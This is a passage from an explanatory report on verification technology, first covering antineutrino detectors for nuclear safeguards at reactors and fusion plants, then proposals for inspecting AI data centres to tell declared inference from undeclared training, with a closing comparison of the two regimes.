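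The Chooz experiment shows that irradiated fuel can be detected from outside while the reactors are off, and that physicists can predict its emissions fairly well. The Arak simulation relied on the same kind of signal to check a core that had stayed shut down. Chooz supports the simulation's use of that signal, but not its assumption that a detector at the surface could pick it out.

The measurement did not separate the pools from the cores. According to the simulation, 44% of the signal came from the pools, or about 39 of the predicted 88 events. The other 49 came from the cores, which hold 410 assemblies when full. On average, then, one assembly in a core contributed about 0.12 events in 17 days:

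- The measurement's uncertainty of 18 events corresponds to about 150 such assemblies.
- At the 2.93 standard deviations used earlier for a reliable alarm, about 440 would have to disappear, more than both cores contain.

At 25 metres, the signal would be 256 times as strong, and one of these assemblies would produce nearly two events a day. If a pool held 100 such assemblies, the detector would record about 16,000 events in 90 days, with a random variation of about 130. A missing assembly would lower the count by about 160, little more than one standard deviation even without background. The predicted count is also uncertain by 7.4%, the equivalent of about seven assemblies.

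Older fuel is even harder to detect. The detectable signal from an assembly falls to a hundredth of its operating level in about 15 hours and to a thousandth in about two and a half years. After ten years, almost all of the remaining signal comes from yttrium-90, whose antineutrinos barely exceed the detection threshold. Most of the fuel at a plant like Bushehr would therefore contribute very little signal, but inspectors there can count the fuel instead.

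A detector might be more useful where fuel is out of sight, such as in a sealed store. The Liverpool team planned to take VIDARR, enlarged to two tonnes, to the Sellafield nuclear site in England to look for antineutrinos from waste.

### Future reactors

Pebble-bed and molten-salt reactors have no fuel assemblies for inspectors to count, and some other planned designs will run for many years with a sealed core. Stewart, Abou-Jaoude and Erickson used simulations to argue in *Nature Communications* in 2019 that antineutrino detectors could help reveal diversion from future designs.

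Later work has been more cautious about small modular reactors, several of which may share one building. Andrew Conant of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said at the 2023 workshop that it is fairly easy to tell whether the group as a whole is running. It is difficult to notice that one unit has stopped unless the detector is close to it. If the nearest unit is 20 metres away and the farthest 60, the far unit contributes a ninth as much to the signal, and a small change in the near unit's power could hide the far unit's shutdown. Several detectors would help, at extra cost.

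Low-power reactors also need bigger detectors. Steven Dazeley of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed detectors with targets of 10 to 100 tonnes, placed a few metres underground, to monitor a whole site from a distance. These would suit reactors whose fuel cannot be counted, but they would lack the mobility that MiniCHANDLER demonstrated.

### Plutonium from a fusion plant

The most favourable case so far is a fusion reactor, which should contain no uranium. It joins two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, and releases fast neutrons. A blanket of lithium compounds surrounds the hot fuel, and the neutrons produce more tritium there. If the operator secretly added uranium, the neutrons would also produce plutonium.

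Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025), in *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, simulated a 1,500 MW fusion reactor with enough uranium in its blanket to make 8 to 10 kg of plutonium in a month. Some of the uranium would inevitably split, releasing antineutrinos and 60 to 85 MW of heat. The study appeared in *Physical Review Applied* in 2026.

A fusion reactor should have no fissions, so almost any fission signal would be suspicious, whereas at a fission power reactor an inspector has to find a small change in a huge signal. The inspector would still have to distinguish the fission signal from cosmic rays and from the antineutrinos that a fusion reactor emits in normal operation, when its neutrons make ordinary materials radioactive. Most of those antineutrinos have too little energy for inverse beta decay. The main exceptions come from lithium-8 and,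 if the reactor has a blanket of molten fluoride salt, fluorine-20.

The three physicists assumed a one-tonne plastic detector 25 metres away, with an efficiency of 25%. They calculated how much plutonium the operator could make before a detection became at least 95% likely, with a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Observation time | Lead-lithium blanket | Molten-salt blanket |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.9 kg | 2.4 kg |
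| 90 days | 1.8 kg | 4.7 kg |
| 360 days | 3.7 kg | 9.9 kg |
| 1,800 days | 8.5 kg | 22.5 kg |

After t days, the smallest production rate the detector can identify has fallen in proportion to 1/√t, but the operator has had t days to produce, so the total that could be produced undetected grows as √t. The detector alone could rule out the production of a significant quantity for only 237 days with molten salt, compared with more than four years with lead-lithium.

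These figures depend on good shielding. The study assumes 20 false events a day, whereas ROADSTR, with a sixteenth of the mass, recorded 356 after its energy selection. The difference is plausible because the plan puts the equivalent of at least 14 metres of water around the detector, and Haghighat and colleagues calculate that one metre of water overhead would cut fast neutrons tenfold. But the planned detector is a fixed, heavily shielded installation, whereas MiniCHANDLER is an 80 kg detector in an unshielded trailer. Physics World's *Antineutrino detectors could spot signs* therefore goes too far in reporting that existing detectors such as MiniCHANDLER are sensitive enough.

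No one has measured the antineutrinos from uranium split by 14 MeV fusion neutrons, so the study relies on calculations. Inspectors may also have simpler options, such as sampling the blanket. No nuclear material should be on the site, so finding uranium or plutonium in a sample would be enough evidence, but the operator would have to let inspectors take one.

### Detection from hundreds of kilometres away

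Very large detectors can pick up antineutrinos from reactors in another region. SNO+, deep underground in Ontario, was the first to do so with pure water (Starr 2026, *Haunting Glow of Nuclear Power Station Was Detected in Water 150 Miles Away*). Most of the antineutrinos came from Ontario's CANDU stations, 250 and 340 km away. In October, Abe, Asaoka and colleagues announced a similar detection with Super-Kamiokande, Japan's much larger water detector (2026, *First observation of electron antineutrinos from nuclear reactors at Super-Kamiokande*).

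These results advance physics more than safeguards. The locations of Ontario's power stations are already known, and satellites find large reactors more easily than antineutrino detectors do. Inspectors would be more interested in a hidden reactor of about 50 MW, but its signal would be dozens of times weaker.

A British-American project called WATCHMAN, later AIT-NEO, was meant to test distant monitoring by putting several thousand tonnes of detector liquid in the Boulby mine in northern England, 26 km from the Hartlepool reactors. For a reactor of the same power, the flux at that distance is about a millionth of what MiniCHANDLER received. *Report of the Topical Group on Neutrino Applications for Snowmass 2021* (2022) still listed the facility as a proposal, but *Remote Reactor Ranging via Antineutrino Oscillations* (2023) described it in the past tense. The mine's physicists turned instead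 to BUTTON, a 30-tonne detector for testing materials and sensors.

### What inspectors say they need

For decades, physicists proposed uses for antineutrino detectors without asking many potential users. But in 2021, for a study called *Nu Tools*, a group working for the US Department of Energy interviewed specialists in safeguards and reactor operation, as well as detector experts.

At most existing reactors, safeguards specialists were satisfied with the tools they already had, and plant operators saw limited value in another power monitor. The study ruled out using antineutrino detectors to find or watch reactors without the host's cooperation, because the detectors would have to be too large and too close. It concluded that they were unlikely to be used at deep repositories, but that there might be a need for a way to check spent fuel inside dry storage casks. It found advanced reactors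 more promising, along with future nuclear deals, where negotiators might want evidence that inspectors can gather without entering the reactor building.

The American team behind the Mobile Antineutrino Demonstrator says it designed its detector around comments from possible users and hosts. The next version will be about five times the size of ROADSTR, or some 300 kg. That should be large enough to demonstrate power monitoring convincingly, but Haghighat and colleagues concede that inspectors have many easier ways to tell whether a reactor is on.

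They argue that the real advantage is measuring plutonium inside a closed core, especially after inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge. For plutonium-production reactors of 20 to 200 MW, they start from the Yongbyon and Arak simulations, which assumed a 5-tonne detector with perfect efficiency. A detector with 25% efficiency would have to weigh 20 tonnes to match it, which is about the limit for a shipping container and 250 times the mass of MiniCHANDLER. It would also need to record more antineutrinos than false events. PROSPECT, which uses liquid scintillator, has done this at the surface, but no plastic detector has yet.

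The IAEA has encouraged research on antineutrino detectors but has not asked for the equipment. In early discussions, the agency and physicists identified both running reactors and spent fuel as possible applications. A more recent IAEA technical meeting on reactor antineutrino data recommended an international working group under the agency's auspices to coordinate research and make better use of limited money. Conant told the 2023 workshop that antineutrino detectors are unlikely to replace established methods but could complement them.

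Cost is difficult to judge because each detector so far has been a one-off, but the hardware gives some idea. ROADSTR's 60 kg of plastic needs 72 light sensors and an 885 kg shield, and a one-tonne detector made of the same bars would need about 1,200 sensors. The Liverpool detector has 1,720 channels. Someone would also have to maintain the equipment, protect its data from tampering and explain its false alarms. Inspecting a light-water reactor takes so few person-days that a detector there would have to be very cheap to save money.

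The price matters less where the usual methods are not enough. If Iran rebuilt Arak or North Korea let inspectors back into Yongbyon, a few million dollars for a detector would be a small part of the cost of an agreement. Negotiators would still have to persuade the host to accept the detector within about 20 metres of the core, and they would need a design that had already worked at a similar reactor. As of late 2026, no publicly known safeguards agreement provides for an antineutrino detector, and the IAEA does not use one in routine inspections.

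## AI data centres: telling declared from undeclared use of the same chips

An AI data centre, like a power reactor, can serve declared or undeclared purposes with the same equipment. Researchers who expect states to agree on limits for AI have therefore begun to design inspections for data centres, borrowing some ideas from nuclear safeguards.

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes those numbers, while inference runs a finished model to produce output such as text. Both usually run on the same graphics processing units (GPUs). Suppose a company declares that its 10,000-GPU data centre only serves an existing model to customers, but it is training a new one there. An inspector would have to detect this without relying on the company's word or its software.

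### How training differs from inference

To answer a customer's prompt, the chips first process all of it at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. They then generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, limited mainly by how fast they can read the model's weights from memory.

A training step begins with a similar forward pass through the model. A backward pass then works out how each weight should change, and an optimiser updates the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much energy per token as the forward pass alone. An inspector can't apply that ratio directly without knowing how many tokens the chips processed.

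In a large training run, thousands of GPUs compute together and then exchange results before the next step, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), computing takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% in between. Inference servers respond to separate requests, so their fluctuations largely cancel out. The combined power swing of 1,000 synchronised servers is 1,000 times that of one server, compared with about 32 times (the square root of 1,000) for 1,000 independent servers.

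Training and inference also differ in their power use over longer periods. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, whereas the power used for inference varies with customers' requests, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training peaks came within about 3% of the hardware's maximum power, while inference left about 21% unused.

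The largest difference is in network traffic. After each training step, machines have to share their gradients, the calculated changes to the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a machine has to send and receive 1.34 terabytes per step. If a step takes ten seconds, that comes to:

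2 × 1.34 TB ÷ 10 s ≈ 270 GB per second

A group of 72 GPUs serving the same model would exchange only about 1.4 MB per second with the outside, nearly 200,000 times less.

Training also needs about 6 to 10 times as much fast memory as inference for a model of the same size, according to *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology. The extra memory holds the gradients and the optimiser's records. Training runs save checkpoints, copies of the changing weights that let the run resume after a fault, whereas an inference server loads its weights once and then only reads them.

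### Early proposals and the RAND framework

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme based on a model's weights. The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in memory. The company would keep enough records of each training run to show inspectors how those weights came about, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock. In the example data centre, every snapshot should match the declared model, and the company would have to explain any that didn't.

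*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the task into checking whether the declared work happened and complied with the rules, whether the known chips did anything else, and whether there are hidden data centres. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

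They treat distinguishing training from inference as only a supplement, because it can't verify a rule that allows some kinds of training and forbids others. It is more useful in the example, where the company has declared no training.

### Counting the chips

A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using cameras and identification numbers that are hard to fake. Chips already in use would be harder to trace. By one estimate they cite, Nvidia shipped about half a million H100 chips in 2023 and was on course for 1.5 to 2 million in 2024.

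Inspectors could use a registry to confirm that the data centre has 10,000 GPUs, but not what the GPUs are used for. From that number, they could work out how much computing the company has to account for, in this case 240,000 GPU-hours a day.

### Reading the power meter

Inspectors could clamp their own meter onto a data centre's supply cable and look for the regular power swings that training produces. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated power records, because real ones from whole data centres are proprietary. Their program divides a five-minute record into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency. It then searches for a swing whose frequency shifts gradually from frame to frame, as happens in real training when chips overheat or slow down.

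With false alarms in 1% of the records, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so hourly electricity bills would be useless.

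A 1% false alarm rate over 288 five-minute periods would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest operator's site. The researchers therefore also combined the results over each day, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. Disguising training made it harder to detect, but the daily test still caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried, which required nearly twice as much computing.

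The method detects a rhythm that may not come from training, because large batches of inference jobs can also run in regular cycles. The simulated inference is the weakest part of the study, because the researchers designed it themselves and have not checked it against real measurements.

Total energy use is much less informative than the rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared computing a meter could miss. The energy cost of an operation varies, so inspectors have to accept a range of readings as consistent with the declared work. The width of that range limits what could be hidden:

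largest hidden work = (highest − lowest plausible energy for declared work and overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The estimated limit on hidden work, based on measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs, is 116% of the machine's capacity in the worst case. It can exceed 100% because the chips perform some operations faster than the declared kind. In a more realistic test, at least 41% was still hidden. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and other restrictions applied, the limit would fall to 5.9%.

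Even 5.9% could matter at a large site. For 10,000 A100s, each capable of 312 trillion operations a second, 5.9% of their capacity is about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, a secret training run would take about 17 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, above which a former US executive order required developers to report a training run. If the same percentage held for 100,000 chips, each three times as fast, the run would take about seven months.

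### Classifying the work on each chip

Inspectors could learn more by measuring each chip separately. Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to machines with eight data-centre GPUs. Their random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy.

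The classifier was at least 99.4% accurate on a GPU model it had not been trained on, although it had been trained on the same jobs running on other chips. When the researchers left one ordinary job at a time out of training, an earlier version classified the unfamiliar job correctly 97.6% of the time on average.

About 3% of the work that was not training was wrongly flagged as training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs doing no training would have about 300 flagged at any moment. An inspector could look for thousands flagged at the same time, since a large training run would need that many. The bigger problem is that the counter readings reach the inspector through the operator's system, so the method works only if tamper-resistant hardware protects them.

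Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that dependence by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the current drops because the chip is mostly waiting for data from memory.

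Disguise lowered detection in both studies, to below 50% in the hardest cases, but Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the loss by adding another test.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a GPU's supply current matched its declared work. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted activities, which were processing prompts, generating answers and standing idle. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

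| Study | Measurement | Hardware | Main result | Unfamiliar jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | built-in counters, once a second | nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 97.6% accuracy on ordinary jobs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | current, 10 million readings a second | one H200 | 97% accuracy | the 97% is for unseen models |
| Kimpson | current, 200,000 readings a second | one H200, one small model | all 188 training episodes detected | flags anything missing from its reference recordings |

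Kimpson's approach needs a complete set of reference recordings. When the recordings left out prompt processing, the detector flagged all of it as undeclared. With a short reference recorded on a single day, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Mistakes in the reference can also make the detector miss undeclared use without causing false alarms, so inspectors need to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with known training runs. A commercial data centre that serves many models would need far more reference recordings than this experiment used.

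Kimpson also found that accuracy on new models doesn't guarantee accuracy in a new setting. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers labelled all of the new prompt-processing recordings as training, while the other labelled only 2.4% that way. Both studies used the same type of chip.

At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 an hour. Less than half an hour of the test was ordinary answer generation, so the true rate in a busy data centre could be much higher. Kimpson compares an alarm to a safeguards anomaly, which calls for an explanation but doesn't prove a violation. An inspector could not investigate a thousand alarms an hour, and nobody has yet tested whether combining the signals from many chips would reduce the number enough.

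### Limiting the links between machines

An agreement could restrict traffic between machines to make training impractical, instead of trying to detect it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two machines with two A100 GPUs each, in a project supervised by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. Training averaged 2 to 3 GB of traffic a second between the machines. Text inference needed about 10 kB a second, and image generation peaked at about 700 kB a second.

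Researchers have proposed a limit of 1 MB a second, at which sending 2 GB would take 33 minutes instead of one second. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeds the limit, so the rules would have to allow for that. The limit withstood the simple workarounds they tested, but they warn that better low-communication training methods could weaken it.

A very large model won't fit on one small machine, so a real data centre would need fast links within each group of GPUs and a bandwidth limit only between groups. Lucid Computing proposes groups of 72 GPUs, each group limited to 125 MB a second. A router would send customers' requests to the groups at random, so that the groups could not easily work together.

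Memory would be another obstacle. Each group would have 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters. Training a model ten times as large would require at least 480 terabytes, the combined memory of about 36 groups. The company estimates that such a run would need at least 350 times as much GPU time as normal.

That estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, and nobody has tested it on real machines. The protection is also weaker for smaller models, according to the brief. If the example company trained a new model no larger than the one it declared, the penalty could be much lower.

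### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, so inspectors can check its content as well as its volume. Taps are much easier to install on a data centre's external connections than between its chips, because the external connections carry far less data. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the external connections would initially cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion site.

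Companies would not want inspectors to read their customers' messages or copy their models. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore propose that the taps record only a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector could later choose some records at random, ask the company for the original data, and check that it is genuine by comparing its hash with the recorded one.

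Computers with no outside connection could then repeat the declared work without leaking the model. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, they run the declared model on the original input and check whether it produces the same output.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that a random sample of n records includes at least one of them is:

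1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Honest results may differ slightly between runs, because GPUs don't always perform calculations in the same order. Inspectors would have to allow for these differences, or the company would have to redesign its software to remove them.

A successful re-run shows that the declared work happened, but the chips could also have done other work. Inspectors would have to compare the computing time needed for the declared work with the 240,000 GPU-hours available each day. If the customers' requests accounted for only 100,000, the company would have to explain what the chips did for the other 140,000. They might really have been idle, and power readings could help to check that.

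### Signed logs

The chips could also keep the records themselves. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved basic software, which could record the code, model and data the chip used and sign each record with a secret key stored in the chip. Baker and colleagues say this could give inspectors the clearest view of the work, because they would not have to infer it from electrical current or network traffic. To reveal secret training, the system would also have to stop the operator from deleting records or preventing the chip from making them.

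The main doubt is whether the chips are secure enough. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in related security technology from Intel and AMD. If a flaw is in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are also vulnerable, but companies can add them to existing data centres and replace them much more cheaply.

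### Reinforcement learning

Much of the training of recent models involves inference, which makes the two harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a set of problems, a checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next set of answers. Generating answers is inference, and it runs on the same software that companies use to serve customers.

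Generating answers also takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49 to 58% of each step in their own tests and cite other measurements of about 70% to over 90%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 to 91% for answers of up to 16,000 tokens and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. If generation took 90% of the time, a perfect classifier would correctly label 90% of a training run as inference. The training recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used did not include reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how well current readings would detect it.

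Other signs would remain. *Jet-RL* (2026) explains that the software has to send the new weights to the inference machines after each update. Sending one full copy of a 6-terabyte model through Lucid Computing's limit of 125 MB a second would take more than 13 hours. The chips would also generate a lot of text that no customer had requested, and taps at the boundary could help reveal this.

Re-running a sample would be a stronger test. After the first update, the model would no longer be the declared one, and its answers would start to differ from the original's. Inspectors could notice this even if the power and traffic looked just like inference, provided the sample included the undeclared work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that inspectors need evidence about individual jobs because the shares of training and inference are not enough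 to judge whether a company is following the rules, an argument that reinforcement learning makes much more convincing.

An agreement would also have to define what counts as undeclared training. If it banned only changes to the weights, a company could generate answers in the declared data centre and use them to train a model elsewhere.

### What is in use in 2026

Some of the components are already in ordinary use. Nvidia GPUs have the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used, and data centres have security cameras. Several chip designers offer or have announced hardware that protects data during processing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits outgoing traffic to make its weights harder to steal. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted protected hardware with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to test a model confidentially.

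None of these amounts to an inspection system. Two groups have built prototypes of network taps, and developers have released a limited version of signed logs. The link limits have run on two machines. Lucid Computing has not yet built its planned first test system. Chip tracking across the whole supply chain, complete signed logs and routine re-running by inspectors remain proposals. As of late 2026, no publicly known international agreement lets inspectors check whether a commercial data centre is training a model.

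Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Training a leading model has involved hundreds of people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. A company would find it hard to hide a training run from so many employees, but it could restrict the work to a small, trusted group. It will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

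## How far the reactor comparison holds for AI

Many researchers who want inspections of AI data centres take the IAEA as their model. Like fuel assemblies, chips are valuable, identifiable objects that come from a small number of factories. But chips don't change as they work, and their output is a file that anyone can copy, so several of the methods that work at reactors are much less effective at a data centre.

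### Chips carry no burnup

Item accounting works for chips much as it does for fuel. The IAEA's practice of checking a plant's layout against its declared design also applies to data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks to make sure a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

Inspectors can learn less from a count about how the operator has used the chips. A reactor consumes its fuel, so an operator who switches to short irradiation needs much more uranium. A GPU needs no extra supplies for training except electricity, which it also uses for inference. Spent fuel also carries a record of its irradiation, and inspectors can measure its caesium-137 decades later. A GPU that trained a model all last year carries no equivalent record. Chip designers would have to build one in, such as signed logs, and inspectors would then depend on the chip's security, whereas fission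 produces the caesium automatically.

### Changing jobs in minutes

An AI cluster is closer to a CANDU reactor, which refuels at full power, than to a light-water reactor, which has to shut down for weeks to replace fuel. The cluster's operator can switch some machines from inference to training within minutes while the others keep serving customers. But every fuel bundle that leaves a CANDU's core has to pass the bundle counters and should then be in the spent fuel pond. When a cluster changes jobs, only data moves, so the closest equivalent to a bundle counter is a network tap, which copies traffic for inspection.

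A surprise visit is a good way to count chips, but to check their use, inspectors need equipment that records continuously between visits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that states insisted on minimum notice for nuclear inspections, in some cases two hours. Nobody could unload a light-water core in that time, but an operator could end an undeclared training job and restart the declared one.

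### Power readings and antineutrinos

A reactor's operator cannot shield its antineutrinos, and can change their number only by changing the power or the fuel. Electricity use is less tightly linked to computing, because the operator chooses the software and can add other work that alters the power pattern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that measuring a whole site's power would be ineffective if power-hungry work unrelated to AI took place in the same building. It recommends data centres that do only AI work. Interference was small at San Onofre, where the second reactor added only about 3% to the antineutrino signal.

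A power meter is small and cheap, and it responds at once, whereas the San Onofre detector took up to five hours to confirm a shutdown. In some cases it can also set a firm upper limit on how much computing a site is doing. An Nvidia H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 MW at full power, not counting other equipment. A site that draws only 2 MW can't be running them all at full power. But a busy inference site also draws a lot of power, and inspectors would then have to work out from the meter readings what the chips are doing.

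### A copy leaves nothing missing

A state that wants the plutonium in spent fuel has to move heavy casks past cameras and then needs an estimated one to three months to make weapon parts. An AI model, by contrast, is ready to use as soon as training ends.

It is also easy to move. The 1.34 terabytes of DeepSeek-R1's weights fit on a portable drive. Even at Lucid Computing's proposed limit of 125 MB a second, a copy would take only about three hours:

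1,340,000 MB ÷ 125 MB per second ≈ 10,700 seconds

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the equivalent of the material unaccounted for is zero and no stocktaking would reveal the loss. Nor could an inspector confirm afterwards that every copy had been deleted, whereas a missing fuel assembly can be found and put back. Inspectors enforcing an agreement on training therefore have to detect a forbidden run while it is still going on. Serving a large model to many users still takes a lot of chips, wherever the file is, so one physical constraint remains.

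### From a computing threshold to an inspection interval

The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, and the time a state would need to turn it into weapon parts. The closest equivalent for AI is a threshold on the number of operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define the most advanced models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 of figures that Anthropic published in December. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

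The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

Take a declared inference cluster of 10,000 H100s. Nvidia gives the chip's peak speed as about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Real training runs achieve much less. Meta reported around 40% when it trained Llama 3.1, a large open model, on up to 16,000 H100s. If the operator secretly switched the whole cluster to training, the time needed to reach 10²⁶ operations would be:

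10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds, or 292 days

Inspectors need to find the run early enough to stop it. Suppose they need two weeks to analyse the records, demand an explanation and get the work halted. The run might start the day after a check, so the longest safe interval is the training time minus 14 days:

| Cluster | Threshold (operations) | Time to reach it | Longest interval between checks |
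|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10²⁶ | 292 days | 278 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 15 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 15 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 10²⁵ | 3 days | none is short enough |

The IAEA's traditional three-month interval would be easily short enough in the first case but far too long in the others. Chips twice as fast would halve the training times. If the operator diverted only a tenth of the cluster, the run would take ten times as long but leave fainter signs. These intervals assume that inspectors check continuous records, because a visit alone could miss a run that had paused or finished.

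One H100 can perform about 1.25 × 10²² training operations in a year, so about 8,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ in that time. A registry could lose track of a few dozen chips without much risk. But if it lost track of 1% of the roughly 500,000 H100s that Nvidia shipped in 2023, the missing 5,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months.

The comparison is weakest on the threshold. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same from year to year, and even the critics who wanted the 8 kg figure cut by a factor of eight were proposing another fixed amount. But the computing needed for a given level of AI falls as methods improve. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The 10²⁶ limit would have allowed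 all of those runs, even if perfectly enforced.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. But 机器之心 reports that he also describes computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, counting chips would still show who can do frontier research, even though the size of a single run no longer shows how capable the resulting model is.

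### What researchers take from nuclear inspections

Baker's 2023 report is conditionally optimistic about verifying rules on large AI training runs through mechanisms built into the chips. It compares the likely obstacles with those that nuclear negotiators overcame. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards. A lack of precedent need not rule out verification, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

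Engineers would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. Baker also acknowledged that states were probably less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear verification.

Secrecy looks harder to protect in AI inspections than the nuclear precedent suggests. Baker cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency disclosing confidential safeguards information since 1970, which is reassuring about inspectors' discretion. But model weights, a data centre's most valuable property, fit on a pocket-sized drive, so an inspector could carry them out of the building, which is impossible with a reactor core. This is a strong reason to prefer the proposed methods that keep inspectors away from the weights.

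The nuclear record gives more reason to trust inspections of declared sites than searches for hidden ones. According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. (North Korea's disputed shutdown at Yongbyon was in 1989, three years before its agreement took effect.) Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which the IAEA failed to notice. Inspections may have deterred diversion, or secret facilities may have been easier, and the record doesn't show which.

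*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more enthusiastic, calling the IAEA's combination of inspections, cameras, sampling and satellite images a "vital role model" and crediting it with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants in the early 2000s. That gives the agency too much credit, because an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002, before IAEA inspectors went there. The paper's other example, the discrepancies in North Korea's declaration, is much better evidence of what inspectors can find for themselves.

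A hidden data centre could be a similar problem. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs well over 100 MW, which is hard to conceal, but one of 10,000 needs only about as much power as a large factory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of only the largest clusters, designed to protect trade secrets. Starting with those clusters is sensible while the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. If it were 10²⁵, about 800 H100s could reach it within a year, and inspectors would have far more sites to cover.

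### Time, enforcement and other models

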